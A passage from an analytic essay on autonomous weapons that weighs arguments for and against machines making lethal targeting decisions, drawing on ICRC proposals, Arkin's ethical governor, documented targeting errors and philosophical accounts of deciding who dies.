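Ramos wants software to inform the decision and a person to make it, although this case seems to support handing the decision to a machine. A tired officer under threat made a mistake that a computer might have avoided, and Ramos accepts that software could have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But the platoon had air support, radios, highly trained soldiers and several reports that all agreed, and the decision was still wrong. Ramos takes this as a warning that good information can mislead in ground combat, and that more data will not always help because someone still has to judge what the data mean.

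Ramos gives other examples of this judgement. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A person at an upstairs window could be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Soldiers tell the difference by inferring intent and weighing behaviour and social cues. Ramos says a computer compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned, and concludes that "AI computes; it does not judge". Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground.

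The firefight supports only part of this argument. It shows that agreement between several sources can give false confidence, and a weapon that relied on the same reports would presumably have fired too. It does not show that people judge such situations better than machines, since a person made the wrong judgment here. The mistake is also an odd example for the argument, because knowing where one's own troops are is closer to a data problem than knowing why a child is crouching by a road. A system that tracked every Ranger's position might have prevented the shooting. Ramos's claim that machines cannot judge is about their abilities, so better machines could prove it wrong.

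The ICRC makes a version of the argument that depends less on the quality of the machine. Suppose a civilian steals weapons from an army base during a war. The law protects the thief from attack if the motive is private gain. But a thief who wants to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack for as long as that lasts. The two thefts might look identical on camera. The ICRC admits that such judgements are already hard for people, but thinks nobody can write them into a target profile. Soldiers' status can also change within seconds if they are wounded or surrender.

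More importantly, whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge whether the attack is lawful without knowing whom it will hit. A commander can hardly assess the intentions of, for example, a thief who has not yet appeared. This would be true even if the weapon interpreted behaviour very well, because the commander would be relying on the weapon's assessment instead of making their own.

Roorda would answer that a commander who has good reason to expect lawful results has done what the law requires. This reply is fairly convincing for tanks in a desert but weaker for people in a town, because no commander can list in advance every way someone there might turn out to be protected. The argument from context is therefore strongest against weapons aimed at people, and the ICRC has built its proposals around that difference.

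### What the ICRC would prohibit

The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, as ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) makes clear. It would ban two kinds, those whose effects the user cannot adequately understand and predict, and those that target people directly. It would restrict the rest in several ways:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.
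- Their users would have to limit how long they operate, over what area and how many attacks they make.
- They could operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off, as far as this is feasible. Otherwise they would need a reliable way of destroying or disabling themselves.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty wording for the ban on targeting people. It would prohibit states from developing or using weapons designed or used so as "to be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or weapons whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The wording closely follows the usual legal description of an anti-personnel mine. The draft text that states were discussing contained no such ban, and it no longer limited targets to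 objects that are military by nature, as an earlier version had.

The limit on objects addresses the same problem as the ban on targeting people. A tank is a military objective whatever it is doing. A bus that carries troops in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon, and a weapon activated in the morning could not reliably tell the difference. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks taken over by soldiers might attack the same kind of truck when it is carrying fleeing families.

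The ICRC also gives reasons beyond the battlefield for banning autonomous weapons that target people. Police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them. These risks are reasons to keep such weapons from existing, even if a careful army could use them lawfully.

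The ICRC's ethical objection is close to the dignity argument. The ICRC (2022) said that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". In August 2026, the ICRC and the UN warned in a joint appeal that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", according to Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to data and machine operations.

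The ICRC (2026) regretted that a review conference in November 2026 failed to agree on an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. On 3 December, its law and policy blog, which also publishes outside contributors, posted *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which restates the case for a specific ban on weapons aimed at people and calls it urgent. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had complained in August that states were not addressing such weapons.

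The ICRC's distinction between people and objects fits the argument from context better than the dignity argument. Under the ICRC's proposals, an autonomous weapon could attack a tank, provided the other restrictions were met, because the target profile describes a vehicle. But a tank usually has three or four people inside, and nobody would have considered them as individuals, so on the dignity argument the attack seems as disrespectful as one on four soldiers walking along a road. The ICRC can defend the distinction on practical grounds, since people in an enemy tank are very likely to be combatants and people on a road may not be. This defence addresses the risk of killing someone protected, but not the crew's dignity.

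### Three functions of human control

Amoroso and Tamburrini would include a vehicle's crew, because they group occupied vehicles with human targets. They derive their rules from three functions that a person controlling a weapon must always perform.

The person must act as a "fail-safe", stopping a weapon that is about to attack civilians or cause excessive harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which a person would be unlikely to do. A person might therefore catch some of a weapon's mistakes even if the weapon made fewer overall than soldiers do.

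The person must also be an "accountability attractor", with enough control for a court to hold them responsible if the weapon does something that would be a war crime. Finally, they must be a "moral agency enactor", so that any decision affecting a person's life can be traced to a human intention. This last function expresses the dignity argument as a requirement for human control.

A person can perform some of these functions without the others. An officer who approves every target without looking closely may be easy to hold responsible, but is a poor fail-safe and has not considered the lives of the people targeted. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that a person can approve a target without really judging it. They ask for weapons that display the reasons for proposing a target, and for operators trained to know where those weapons fail.

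To apply the functions, they adapt the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's scale of five levels of control and use it to set out which exceptions states could agree on.

| What the person does | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|
| Selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| Chooses among targets that a program suggests | Always |
| Approves or rejects a target that a program has selected | By agreement, for planned attacks on known targets, or for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as some deserts |
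| Supervises a weapon that selects and attacks, and can stop it | By agreement, for weapons that only defend against objects such as incoming missiles |
| Takes no part after activation | Never, unless limits on area and time are so tight that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person |

South Korea's Super aEgis II, a robotic gun that guards the border with North Korea, can reportedly select and fire at people by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini might accept its use in the demilitarised zone, where there should be no civilians, but only if a person approves each target first. They want someone to check, before the gun fires, that the people in its sights are not wounded or surrendering, so having a person who can only stop the gun would not be enough.

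Their scheme differs from the ICRC's mainly in how it treats weapons that no rule mentions. A person must choose the target by default, so a government could not exploit a gap in the rules by building a new kind of weapon. Its weakness is that it relies on states to negotiate exceptions weapon by weapon, when they have struggled to begin negotiating at all.

### A ban in disguise?

Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks that some demands for human control are "bans in disguise". If control means that a person must be able to intervene during the attack, no weapon that operates without supervision can qualify, however carefully its user limits it. Wood argues that the limits themselves can provide control, because a weapon that stays within them carries out the will of the person who launched it, even if that person can no longer reach it.

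Wood illustrates this with an office thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and adjusts the heating to suit. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat turns the heating down. A colleague with a medical condition comes to a meeting in the cold room and may become ill. In the example, the owner could change the setting only early that morning. The thermostat had no information about the moral reason to keep the room warm, but Wood thinks it was still under the owner's control and that the owner is at fault for forgetting about the colleague.

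This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a device must itself respond to moral reasons before a person can control it, but it is weaker against the argument from context. The owner knew that the colleague was coming and could have planned for it. Someone who launches a weapon to search for fighters in a town does not know who will walk into its path, and may have no advance information to remember. If the colleague had arrived unannounced, the owner would have wanted to change the setting at that moment, which Wood's example does not allow.

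Wood shows that an unsupervised weapon can be under control in an ordinary sense. This does not answer the dignity argument either, because a person can control a device without having considered everyone it affects. Critics who want more than ordinary control should say so openly, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do when they exclude nearly all weapons that operate without a person after activation.

### Each victim, each attack or each target

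People who say that a person must make the decision to kill may want a person to approve each victim, each attack or each target. These demands can have very different results.

The dignity argument, read literally, suggests that a person must approve each victim. That requirement would rule out the shelling of the trench, the missile strike on the headquarters and almost any bomb dropped on a building. Neither the ICRC nor Amoroso and Tamburrini ask for this.

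Approval of each attack is closer to the wording campaigners have used. Wood traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who in 2013 called for such control "over individual attacks". But the demand is unclear without a definition of one attack. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that strikes ten vehicles over three hours. If the whole flight is a single attack, the commander approved it at launch, and the approved process already meets the demand.

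The ICRC instead counts each time the weapon selects and engages a person or object as a separate attack, so the flight contains ten. It holds that all ten begin when a person activates the weapon, because no person makes a judgement after that. The commander must therefore be satisfied at launch that all ten will be lawful, whatever triggers them. For weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC accepts this advance judgement if the limits are strict enough, and does not ask for fresh approval before each strike.

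When people are the targets, both the ICRC and Amoroso and Tamburrini in effect require that someone choose or approve the particular person, group or vehicle before the weapon attacks it. A target can contain several victims, as a column of tanks does, and the person approving it does not need to know who they are. The two positions still differ mainly over tank crews, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini would protect in the same way as soldiers on foot.

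## The case that machines may make the judgement, and the record of lethal mistakes

Civilians near a battle have good reason to want whichever attacker is least likely to kill them by mistake. If autonomous weapons made fewer such mistakes than soldiers, these civilians could ask an army to use them, even though no person would judge each attack. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case that machines could make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The argument for using them depends on a moral claim about what armies owe potential victims and a factual claim about how often people and machines kill the wrong person.

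### What potential victims could ask for

Suppose an army plans to attack fighters in a village where 600 civilians live. In this invented example, soldiers would wrongly kill six of the civilians, and an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill two. A wrongful death here means the death of someone whom the law protected, not one that a commander lawfully accepted as a side effect. Nobody knows beforehand who will die, so each villager faces a risk of 1 percent from the soldiers and about 0.3 percent from the weapon. A commander who sends the soldiers because a person ought to make the decision triples the risk to every villager. Most of the villagers would probably prefer the lower risk to having a person decide.

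CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses operations for the US military, cites a version of this argument by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. They hold that states must make the risk from autonomous weapons as low as the available technology allows, and that using the weapons raises no moral dilemma if they pose less risk to civilians than human soldiers do. CNA adds that the duty of precaution in Article 57 might require armies to use autonomous weapons if they had a lower error rate than soldiers.

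Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres argue that sufficiently advanced autonomous weapons could become the only ethical means of waging war. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues only against banning them and leaves open whether armies should use them.

The village example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the weapon's mistakes are spread evenly. Machines tend to repeat a mistake, as the tank hunter might with one model of harvester. Suppose 60 of the villagers are farmers who carry long tools, and both of the weapon's victims are farmers because it confuses hoes with rifles. The weapon still kills fewer people in total, but each farmer's risk has risen from 1 percent to 3.3 percent. The farmers' neighbours can ask for the weapon because of its effect on their own risk, and the farmers can object to it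 on the same grounds.

Using machines may also change the number of attacks. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill someone in 4 percent of attacks and a machine does so in 2 percent. If the machine is cheap enough that the army launches 300 attacks instead of 100, the number of attacks with a wrongful death rises from four to six. A lower error rate is therefore a reason to use the machine in a particular attack, but not necessarily to buy thousands of them.

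The argument also offers little to enemy soldiers, since killing them is usually lawful whoever does it. Someone who accepts the dignity argument can agree that the weapon would spare four villagers and still object that using it shows no respect for the fighters. But they must hold that the fighters' claim to have a human decide whether to kill them outweighs four villagers' lives, which would be hard to justify to the villagers.

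### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, expects machines to behave better in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and he thinks soldiers set a low standard. He cites a 2006 survey by the US Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating civilians by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents, and fewer than half would report a member of their team for unethical behaviour. Respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians. These findings concern attitudes and non-lethal abuse, so they don't show how often soldiers wrongly kill.

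Arkin gives several reasons why a machine could do better than a soldier. It has no anger or fear, may have better sensors, and can combine reports from many sources much faster. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. This last advantage is probably the most important, but a remote-controlled machine has it too, because its operator is not in danger. A robot without emotions will not take revenge on a village, but it will also carry out an order to destroy one unless somebody has designed it to refuse.

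Arkin's "ethical governor" is an attempt to build it in. His laboratory developed a prototype with US Army funding and tested it in simulation. The governor is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. Arkin named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. When the robot proposes a lethal attack, the software works through these steps:

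1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a hospital".
2. It checks the statements against a list of prohibitions, which programmers have taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it.
3. It checks whether the mission's orders oblige the robot to attack this kind of target. If they do not, the governor blocks the attack even though no rule forbids it.
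4. It forecasts the harm to civilians and buildings. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for a release point that would destroy the target with the least harm, and looks up in a table whether a target of this importance justifies that much. If not, it tries a less effective weapon.
5. It permits the attack if some combination of weapon and release point passes. Otherwise it suppresses the attack and tells the operator which rule was the obstacle.

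In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because its rules treated the cemetery as protected cultural property. In another, the drone found a convoy with a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi nearby. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and allowed the attack. The values in its table were hypothetical, and who should set real ones is a difficult question.

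The governor could apply rules to a situation, but it relied on other software to describe the situation correctly. Arkin and his colleagues assumed that robots would eventually be able to tell combatants from civilians and measure their own uncertainty. In both missions, the drone had already identified its target. If the sensors reported a farmer as a fighter with high confidence, the governor would approve the killing even if every later step worked as designed.

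Arkin's list of "daunting problems remaining" includes improving target discrimination, putting the law into a form that a machine can reason with in real time, adjusting a machine's behaviour after it has broken a rule, and making clear who is responsible for it. He told the technology writer Hyman that he had received little or no feedback on the finished project and did not know whether the Pentagon would use it.

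A machine that follows its rules may still do more harm than the people it replaces. CNA illustrates this with a 2015 study of early self-driving cars, which crashed five times as often as ordinary cars although they were never at fault. They obeyed the traffic rules but did not anticipate other people's bad driving. The figures are far too old to describe self-driving cars today, but they show why Arkin's standard has to be the number of people killed rather than compliance with rules.

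Arkin does hold himself to that standard. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he accepts autonomous weapons only if they avoid civilian casualties better than soldiers do. Arkin (2015) supported a moratorium on developing and deploying them until researchers find out whether they can do this, and said he was not averse to a ban if they cannot. He would limit them to narrow tasks, such as countering snipers, guarding a perimeter or clearing rooms, and use them alongside soldiers in wars between states, not against insurgents. Clearing rooms is a surprising choice, since soldiers who enter a house may well find a family inside.

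### Deptula's operational version

In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula draws on his experience as a US Air Force general who commanded the force patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The Iraqi military placed air-defence weapons there next to legally protected sites, so Deptula ordered the use of inert bombs, which contain no explosive and do their damage by impact. They destroyed weapons that his aircraft could not lawfully have attacked with explosives. He expects autonomy to make munitions even more accurate, so that forces can use smaller warheads or none.

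He also expects fewer cases of mistaken identity. Target-recognition software does not suffer from hunger, stress or lack of sleep, and an uncrewed aircraft can usually watch a target for longer before anyone has to decide. He adds that the side that finds and strikes targets faster may end a war sooner, with fewer deaths on both sides.

The inert bombs show what accuracy can do once somebody has chosen the right target. They are little evidence of whether software can choose it, because people chose the targets over Iraq, and an accurate weapon will still hit the wrong building if it is aimed there. Deptula gives no error rates for people or machines. At one point he argues by definition that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate because they "can select targets", but the same argument would apply to landmines, which select their victims by weight.

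He wants to use the machine's speed both to strike sooner and to leave more time for watching. A force can't use the same minutes for both, and one that fears the enemy will shoot first will be tempted to strike sooner. Unlike Arkin, he opposes bans and tight restrictions even before anyone has shown a benefit to civilians, largely because he thinks Russia and China will develop the weapons anyway. That argument is about winning wars, and it would apply even if the machines made more mistakes than soldiers.

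### How people have killed the wrong targets

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight across the Persian Gulf, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming in to attack. The ship's Aegis system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

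The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked properly. It concluded that stress had probably played a large part, and that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, which the investigators called "scenario fulfilment". Arkin argues that robots need not be prone to this. The crew did have one misleading clue, a military identification code that an operator attributed to the airliner but that probably came from an aircraft on the ground in Iran. But the rest of the data contradicted this clue, and software that compared the reported descent with the recorded climb could have exposed the mistake.

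On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew meant to attack a Taliban-held building a few hundred metres away. According to the US military's investigation, the crew had taken off in a hurry without a normal briefing or the list of protected sites, and the aircraft's data links then failed. Its targeting system at first pointed to an empty field, so the crew looked for a building that matched a spoken description and settled on the hospital. When the system later pointed to the correct building, the crew still relied on the description. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, which had access to the list, but nobody there realised that the coordinates matched a protected site.

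An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had attacked the city's airport, and US forces had intelligence that another attacker might use a white Toyota Corolla. They followed such a car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the containers they took for explosives probably held water. A US Air Force review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found that a child was visible on video two minutes before the launch. The people who decided to strike were in no danger from the car but feared for the troops at the airport, so a machine's lack of self-preservation would not have removed the urgency.

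Three notorious cases cannot show how common such errors are, but CNA looked at US operations more broadly and found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers whose post had been attacked every day for a week saw people who seemed to be digging on a nearby ridge, one apparently with a weapon slung over the back. The soldiers opened fire, killing one girl and wounding four. The girls were between 6 and 17 and had been cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers had taken them for men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass.

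In Uruzgan province in 2010, analysts watching drone video reported children in a convoy. The drone's crew did not pass this on to the troops on the ground, who were relying on the crew's descriptions, and a helicopter attack then caused 23 civilian casualties. Soldiers also mistake their own side for the enemy. CNA reports that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 US casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003.

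Software would have helped with some of these errors much more than others. At Kunduz, the military knew where the hospital was, and a simple program could have compared the coordinates and stopped the gunship. In Uruzgan, the analysts' report could have gone straight to the troops. In Kunar and Kabul, however, people misread what they saw, and a machine would have had to interpret the same scenes more accurately. Girls with sickles on a ridge that insurgents had used before might well match a target profile for armed fighters. More data would not necessarily have helped, as Ramos's firefight in Khowst showed.

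A program could have prevented the Kunduz attack just by blocking the strike or warning the crew, with no power to attack. Much of the record of human error is therefore stronger evidence for giving soldiers better software than for letting software choose targets and fire. To justify an autonomous weapon, its supporters have to show that it makes fewer mistakes than a well-equipped crew with such warnings, which is much harder than showing that it makes fewer than the crew of the *Vincennes*.

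People can also improve without new machines. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed its procedures to protect civilians. Planners studied what normal life in an area looked like before an operation, and placed snipers in advance so that troops would have less need for artillery or bombs. CNA reports that the force then caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions or its own troops. CNA thinks a key reason was that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. This supports Roorda and Ekelhof's emphasis on the earlier stages of targeting at least as much as it supports Arkin.

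### What happened when machines attacked

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March, one battery's system misidentified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The jet did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because the jet's equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and launched a missile in what they believed was self-defence, killing both men in the jet.

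People did less in the second case, which CNA reconstructs. On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from Baghdad. An early-warning aircraft had identified them as friendly, but the Patriot system did not connect that report with its own radar tracks. It classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile. An operator ordered the launchers into their operating mode without examining the track. A few seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot.

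CNA calls Patriot's functions automated, not autonomous. But once the operator had switched the launchers over, the system acted as an autonomous weapon for a few seconds. The failure involved software that misread the jet, an operator who didn't check, and planners who had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. CNA also faults training and doctrine for not teaching operators to compare their radar picture with other information. The tendency to trust a machine's output too readily may have made this worse.

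Patriot relied on fixed criteria to identify aircraft and missiles. Reports of weapons that use AI to find people are much more recent, and the evidence for them is uneven. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that in a 2024 test near Bakhmut, ten small drones flew to the front line and attacked whatever they found, with no radio or video link to an operator. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

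If this is true, the drones were fully autonomous, because software chose which soldiers to attack within an area and time that people had set. But the story comes from one person in the industry, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

Even if the account is accurate, it provides little evidence about mistakes, because nobody was watching to see whether the soldiers were surrendering or already out of action. Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the drones did not try to tell soldiers from civilians at all. If the drones hit no civilians, it was because people had picked an area without any. That would be control through the approved process, as Roorda describes it, and would not show whether software can make the judgement Arkin hopes it can.

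The evidence from Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, is better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, near a petrol station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes them as the first civilians whose deaths Ukraine has attributed to such a drone. The New York Times interviewed the Ukrainian officials and experts who had examined the wreckage, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their findings.

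The drones in these attacks carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage. The data on the drone's computer was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images it used for navigation and code indicating what kinds of target it could recognise. They believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picks the final target there, for instance a propane tank.

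Ukrainian officials have an obvious interest in having this account believed. The New York Times did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people, although its reporters saw two others with the same type of computer. Still, physical evidence from several drones is much stronger than one manufacturer's recollection.

The immediate cause of the deaths was apparently bad navigation; the software does not seem to have mistaken the victims for a target. According to Tu.no's Norwegian report *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, and its remains killed them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. A pilot might have steered round the building, though piloted drones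 also crash. The operators had also chosen to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, which would have endangered people nearby even if the drone had hit the station's propane tank.

### Why the cases do not give error rates

The three notorious American mistakes killed 342 people, while the Patriot and Zaporizhzhia cases killed six. These totals do not show that machines are safer, because people have made far more decisions to attack. Comparing error rates would require the number of attacks as well as the number of mistakes. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine has run its own tests in Crimea, but the reports do not give the number of attacks.

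CNA cites a study of Afghanistan which found that drones caused incidents with civilian casualties at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, despite their excellent cameras and small munitions. The reasons included a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information. Units had also trusted the drones' precision and adopted inadequate targeting procedures. The result is evidence against Deptula's inference that better sensors lead to fewer wrongful deaths, though not against autonomy itself, since people flew these drones by remote control.

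The number of known autonomous attacks is also far too small to establish a low error rate. Even if all ten drones near Bakhmut had hit only lawful targets, that result would not rule out an error rate of one in four by the usual 95 percent standard. If errors were independent, a weapon that attacks wrongly 26 percent of the time would still make ten attacks without error about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

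By the same calculation, an army can be 95 percent confident that a weapon's error rate is below p only after n attacks in a row without a wrongful one, where (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05.

| Soldiers' rate of wrongful attacks | Clean attacks needed to show that the machine's rate is lower |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single mistake would raise these numbers. They would also have to be higher if errors were not independent, which is likely when every weapon runs the same software. A thousand attacks without a mistake in one desert would reveal little about how the weapon would perform in a town.

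The tasks also differ. Autonomous weapons have mostly defended ships and bases against missiles, while soldiers deal with people in villages. CNA recommends introducing autonomy first where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, and moving to harder places later. This approach is sensible for safety, but it would make the machines' early record look better than soldiers' simply because their work was easier.

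Cases like Kunduz and Kabul add a further bias, because they are famous as human failures. An engineer could replay them and perhaps show that software would have avoided them all, but this would leave out the mistakes the same software might make in thousands of other situations that people handled correctly.

Machine errors may also be harder to discover. The inquiry into Flight 655 could compare the crew's reports with the ship's recorded data, but Small Wars Journal warns that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. If nobody finds the victims, the weapon's record will understate its mistakes. Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia drone's computer only because it survived and nobody had encrypted it.

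A fair comparison would need the following data for both autonomous weapons and crews:

- every attack, including those in which nothing went wrong, and every occasion on which the crew or the weapon held fire
- the kind of target, the surroundings and the number of civilians nearby, so that analysts can compare similar attacks
- who died and whether they were lawful targets, as established by investigators from outside the unit
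- the sensor recordings and the version of the software, because an update can change the error rate overnight

Armies could collect some of this evidence without letting a machine fire at anyone. They could run the targeting software alongside human crews without showing them its output, record what it would have attacked, and compare its choices and the crews' with what investigators later learn. Some crews should also receive the software's warnings, because the real alternative to an autonomous weapon is a human crew with that help.

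Software that uses a crew's camera cannot move closer for a better look, so a silent trial would not test one of the main advantages that Arkin claims for robots. It would also miss some of their weaknesses, because an enemy has little reason to learn how to fool software that never fires. Such trials would still be the natural place to start under Arkin's moratorium, which rules out gathering the evidence from real autonomous attacks. Russia's tests in Zaporizhzhia are already producing that evidence, and they are harming the people who live there.

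## Is authorising a killing the same as deciding who dies?

A commander approves attacks on "any tank in this box until noon". At ten o'clock an autonomous weapon finds a tank on a farm track and destroys it, killing the three people inside. The commander had never heard of them and did not know a tank was there. Whether the commander decided that they would die depends on how one describes the decision.

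Philosophers say that people decide things "under a description", a phrase made well known by Elizabeth Anscombe. A diner who orders the soup of the day may get leek soup without having decided on leek. In the same way, the commander decided to kill these three people under the description "whoever is in an enemy tank in this box before noon", but made no decision about them as individuals. Defenders of the approved process think this is enough, at least when the limits are tight, while their critics want a decision about the particular target.

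Something has to settle which crew dies, but it need not be a decision. In the Roman punishment called decimation, soldiers in a disgraced unit drew lots, and their comrades killed one man in ten. The general decided that a tenth of the unit would die. The lots settled which men, and nobody chose them. So someone can decide to kill without anyone deciding who dies. The general still had those men killed, and it would be absurd for him to deny it because they were picked by lot.

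### Orders to people and orders to machines

Most military orders leave something open. These five cases differ in how much they leave open and in what settles it.

| Who or what carries out the order | What the order settles | What it leaves open | What settles the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sniper told to shoot a particular officer | The victim | Whether and when to fire | The sniper's judgement |
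| A homing missile fired at a chosen tank | The tank | The exact point of impact | A sensor that tracks the tank |
| An anti-vehicle mine | The place and the trigger weight | Which vehicle, and when | Whatever drives over it |
| A soldier told to hold a street | The place and the purpose | Whom to shoot, if anyone | The soldier's judgement |
| An autonomous weapon sent to find tanks | The area, the hours and the target profile | Which tank, where and when | A match between sensor readings and the profile |

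A soldier in the street has more freedom to choose victims than an autonomous weapon, which attacks only what matches its target profile. If commanders failed to decide who dies whenever their orders left the victims open, ordinary infantry orders would be worse than orders to use autonomous weapons. But the soldier then decides whom to kill. With a homing missile, nobody makes a later decision, but hardly anything is left to decide because the operator chose which tank to attack. With a mine or an autonomous weapon, the order leaves the victims open and no person chooses them later.

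MacIntosh (2017), a philosopher, argues that deploying a robot is not much different from deploying a soldier, because in both cases people hand a task to an agent they do not then directly control, and law and morality have long dealt with such arrangements. MacIntosh makes an exception for the limits of robot technology at a given time, and that exception could be large. An officer who sends out a soldier relies on the soldier's judgement about people the officer has not seen, and can rely on a robot in this way only if it has comparable judgement.

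In another paper, MacIntosh defends autonomous weapons as "fire-and-forget" weapons, a term people normally use for missiles. That comparison supports having the person who fires the weapon decide nearly everything before launch, whereas comparing the weapon to a soldier supports letting it decide a good deal after launch.

### When a weapon selects a target

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon say that it "selects" targets, which sounds like deciding. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, takes selecting to mean choosing between alternatives by some set of criteria. In NATO's process, this is a long chain of choices that narrows a pool of candidates. It begins before anyone has found an individual target and ends with "positive identification", when the people about to fire confirm that their target is the one their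 superiors approved. No current weapon performs the entire chain, so people always do part of the selecting.

On Sari's account, a homing missile selects nothing, because its operator has already picked the target. Nor does a typical mine, which reacts to whatever sets it off without comparing candidates. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, does select. It works in these steps:

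1. People decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, build a library of their signals and set how close a match must be.
2. They launch the Harpy into an area, possibly without knowing where any radar is.
3. The Harpy circles and compares each signal it detects with the library.
4. If a signal matches, the Harpy dives at its source. No person confirms the target.

People choose a category of target, and the weapon finds individual targets within it. The match in the fourth step replaces validation and an officer's approval.

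Sari's distinction between mines and the Harpy is not clear-cut, because some mines also select among targets. An anti-vehicle mine may not detonate under a pedestrian, and the CAPTOR mine attacked submarines but not ships. CAPTOR stayed in place and the Harpy flies, but this makes little difference to whether anyone decided that a crew would die, because each device checks objects that no person has seen against criteria that people wrote.

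Sari's second example is a harder case, based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns to recognise types of target from their appearance. Normally an operator assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks those it finds and divides its attacks among them. One crew might then live because another ranked higher. This looks more like deciding who dies, although people would still have written the criteria.

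It would also identify its targets less directly. The Harpy recognises a radar by its transmissions, which are what make it a radar, whereas this weapon would rely on visual features usually associated with military vehicles. Sari adds that if such a system adjusted its own target profiles, it would be hard to tell whether the system was applying a human classification or making a new one.

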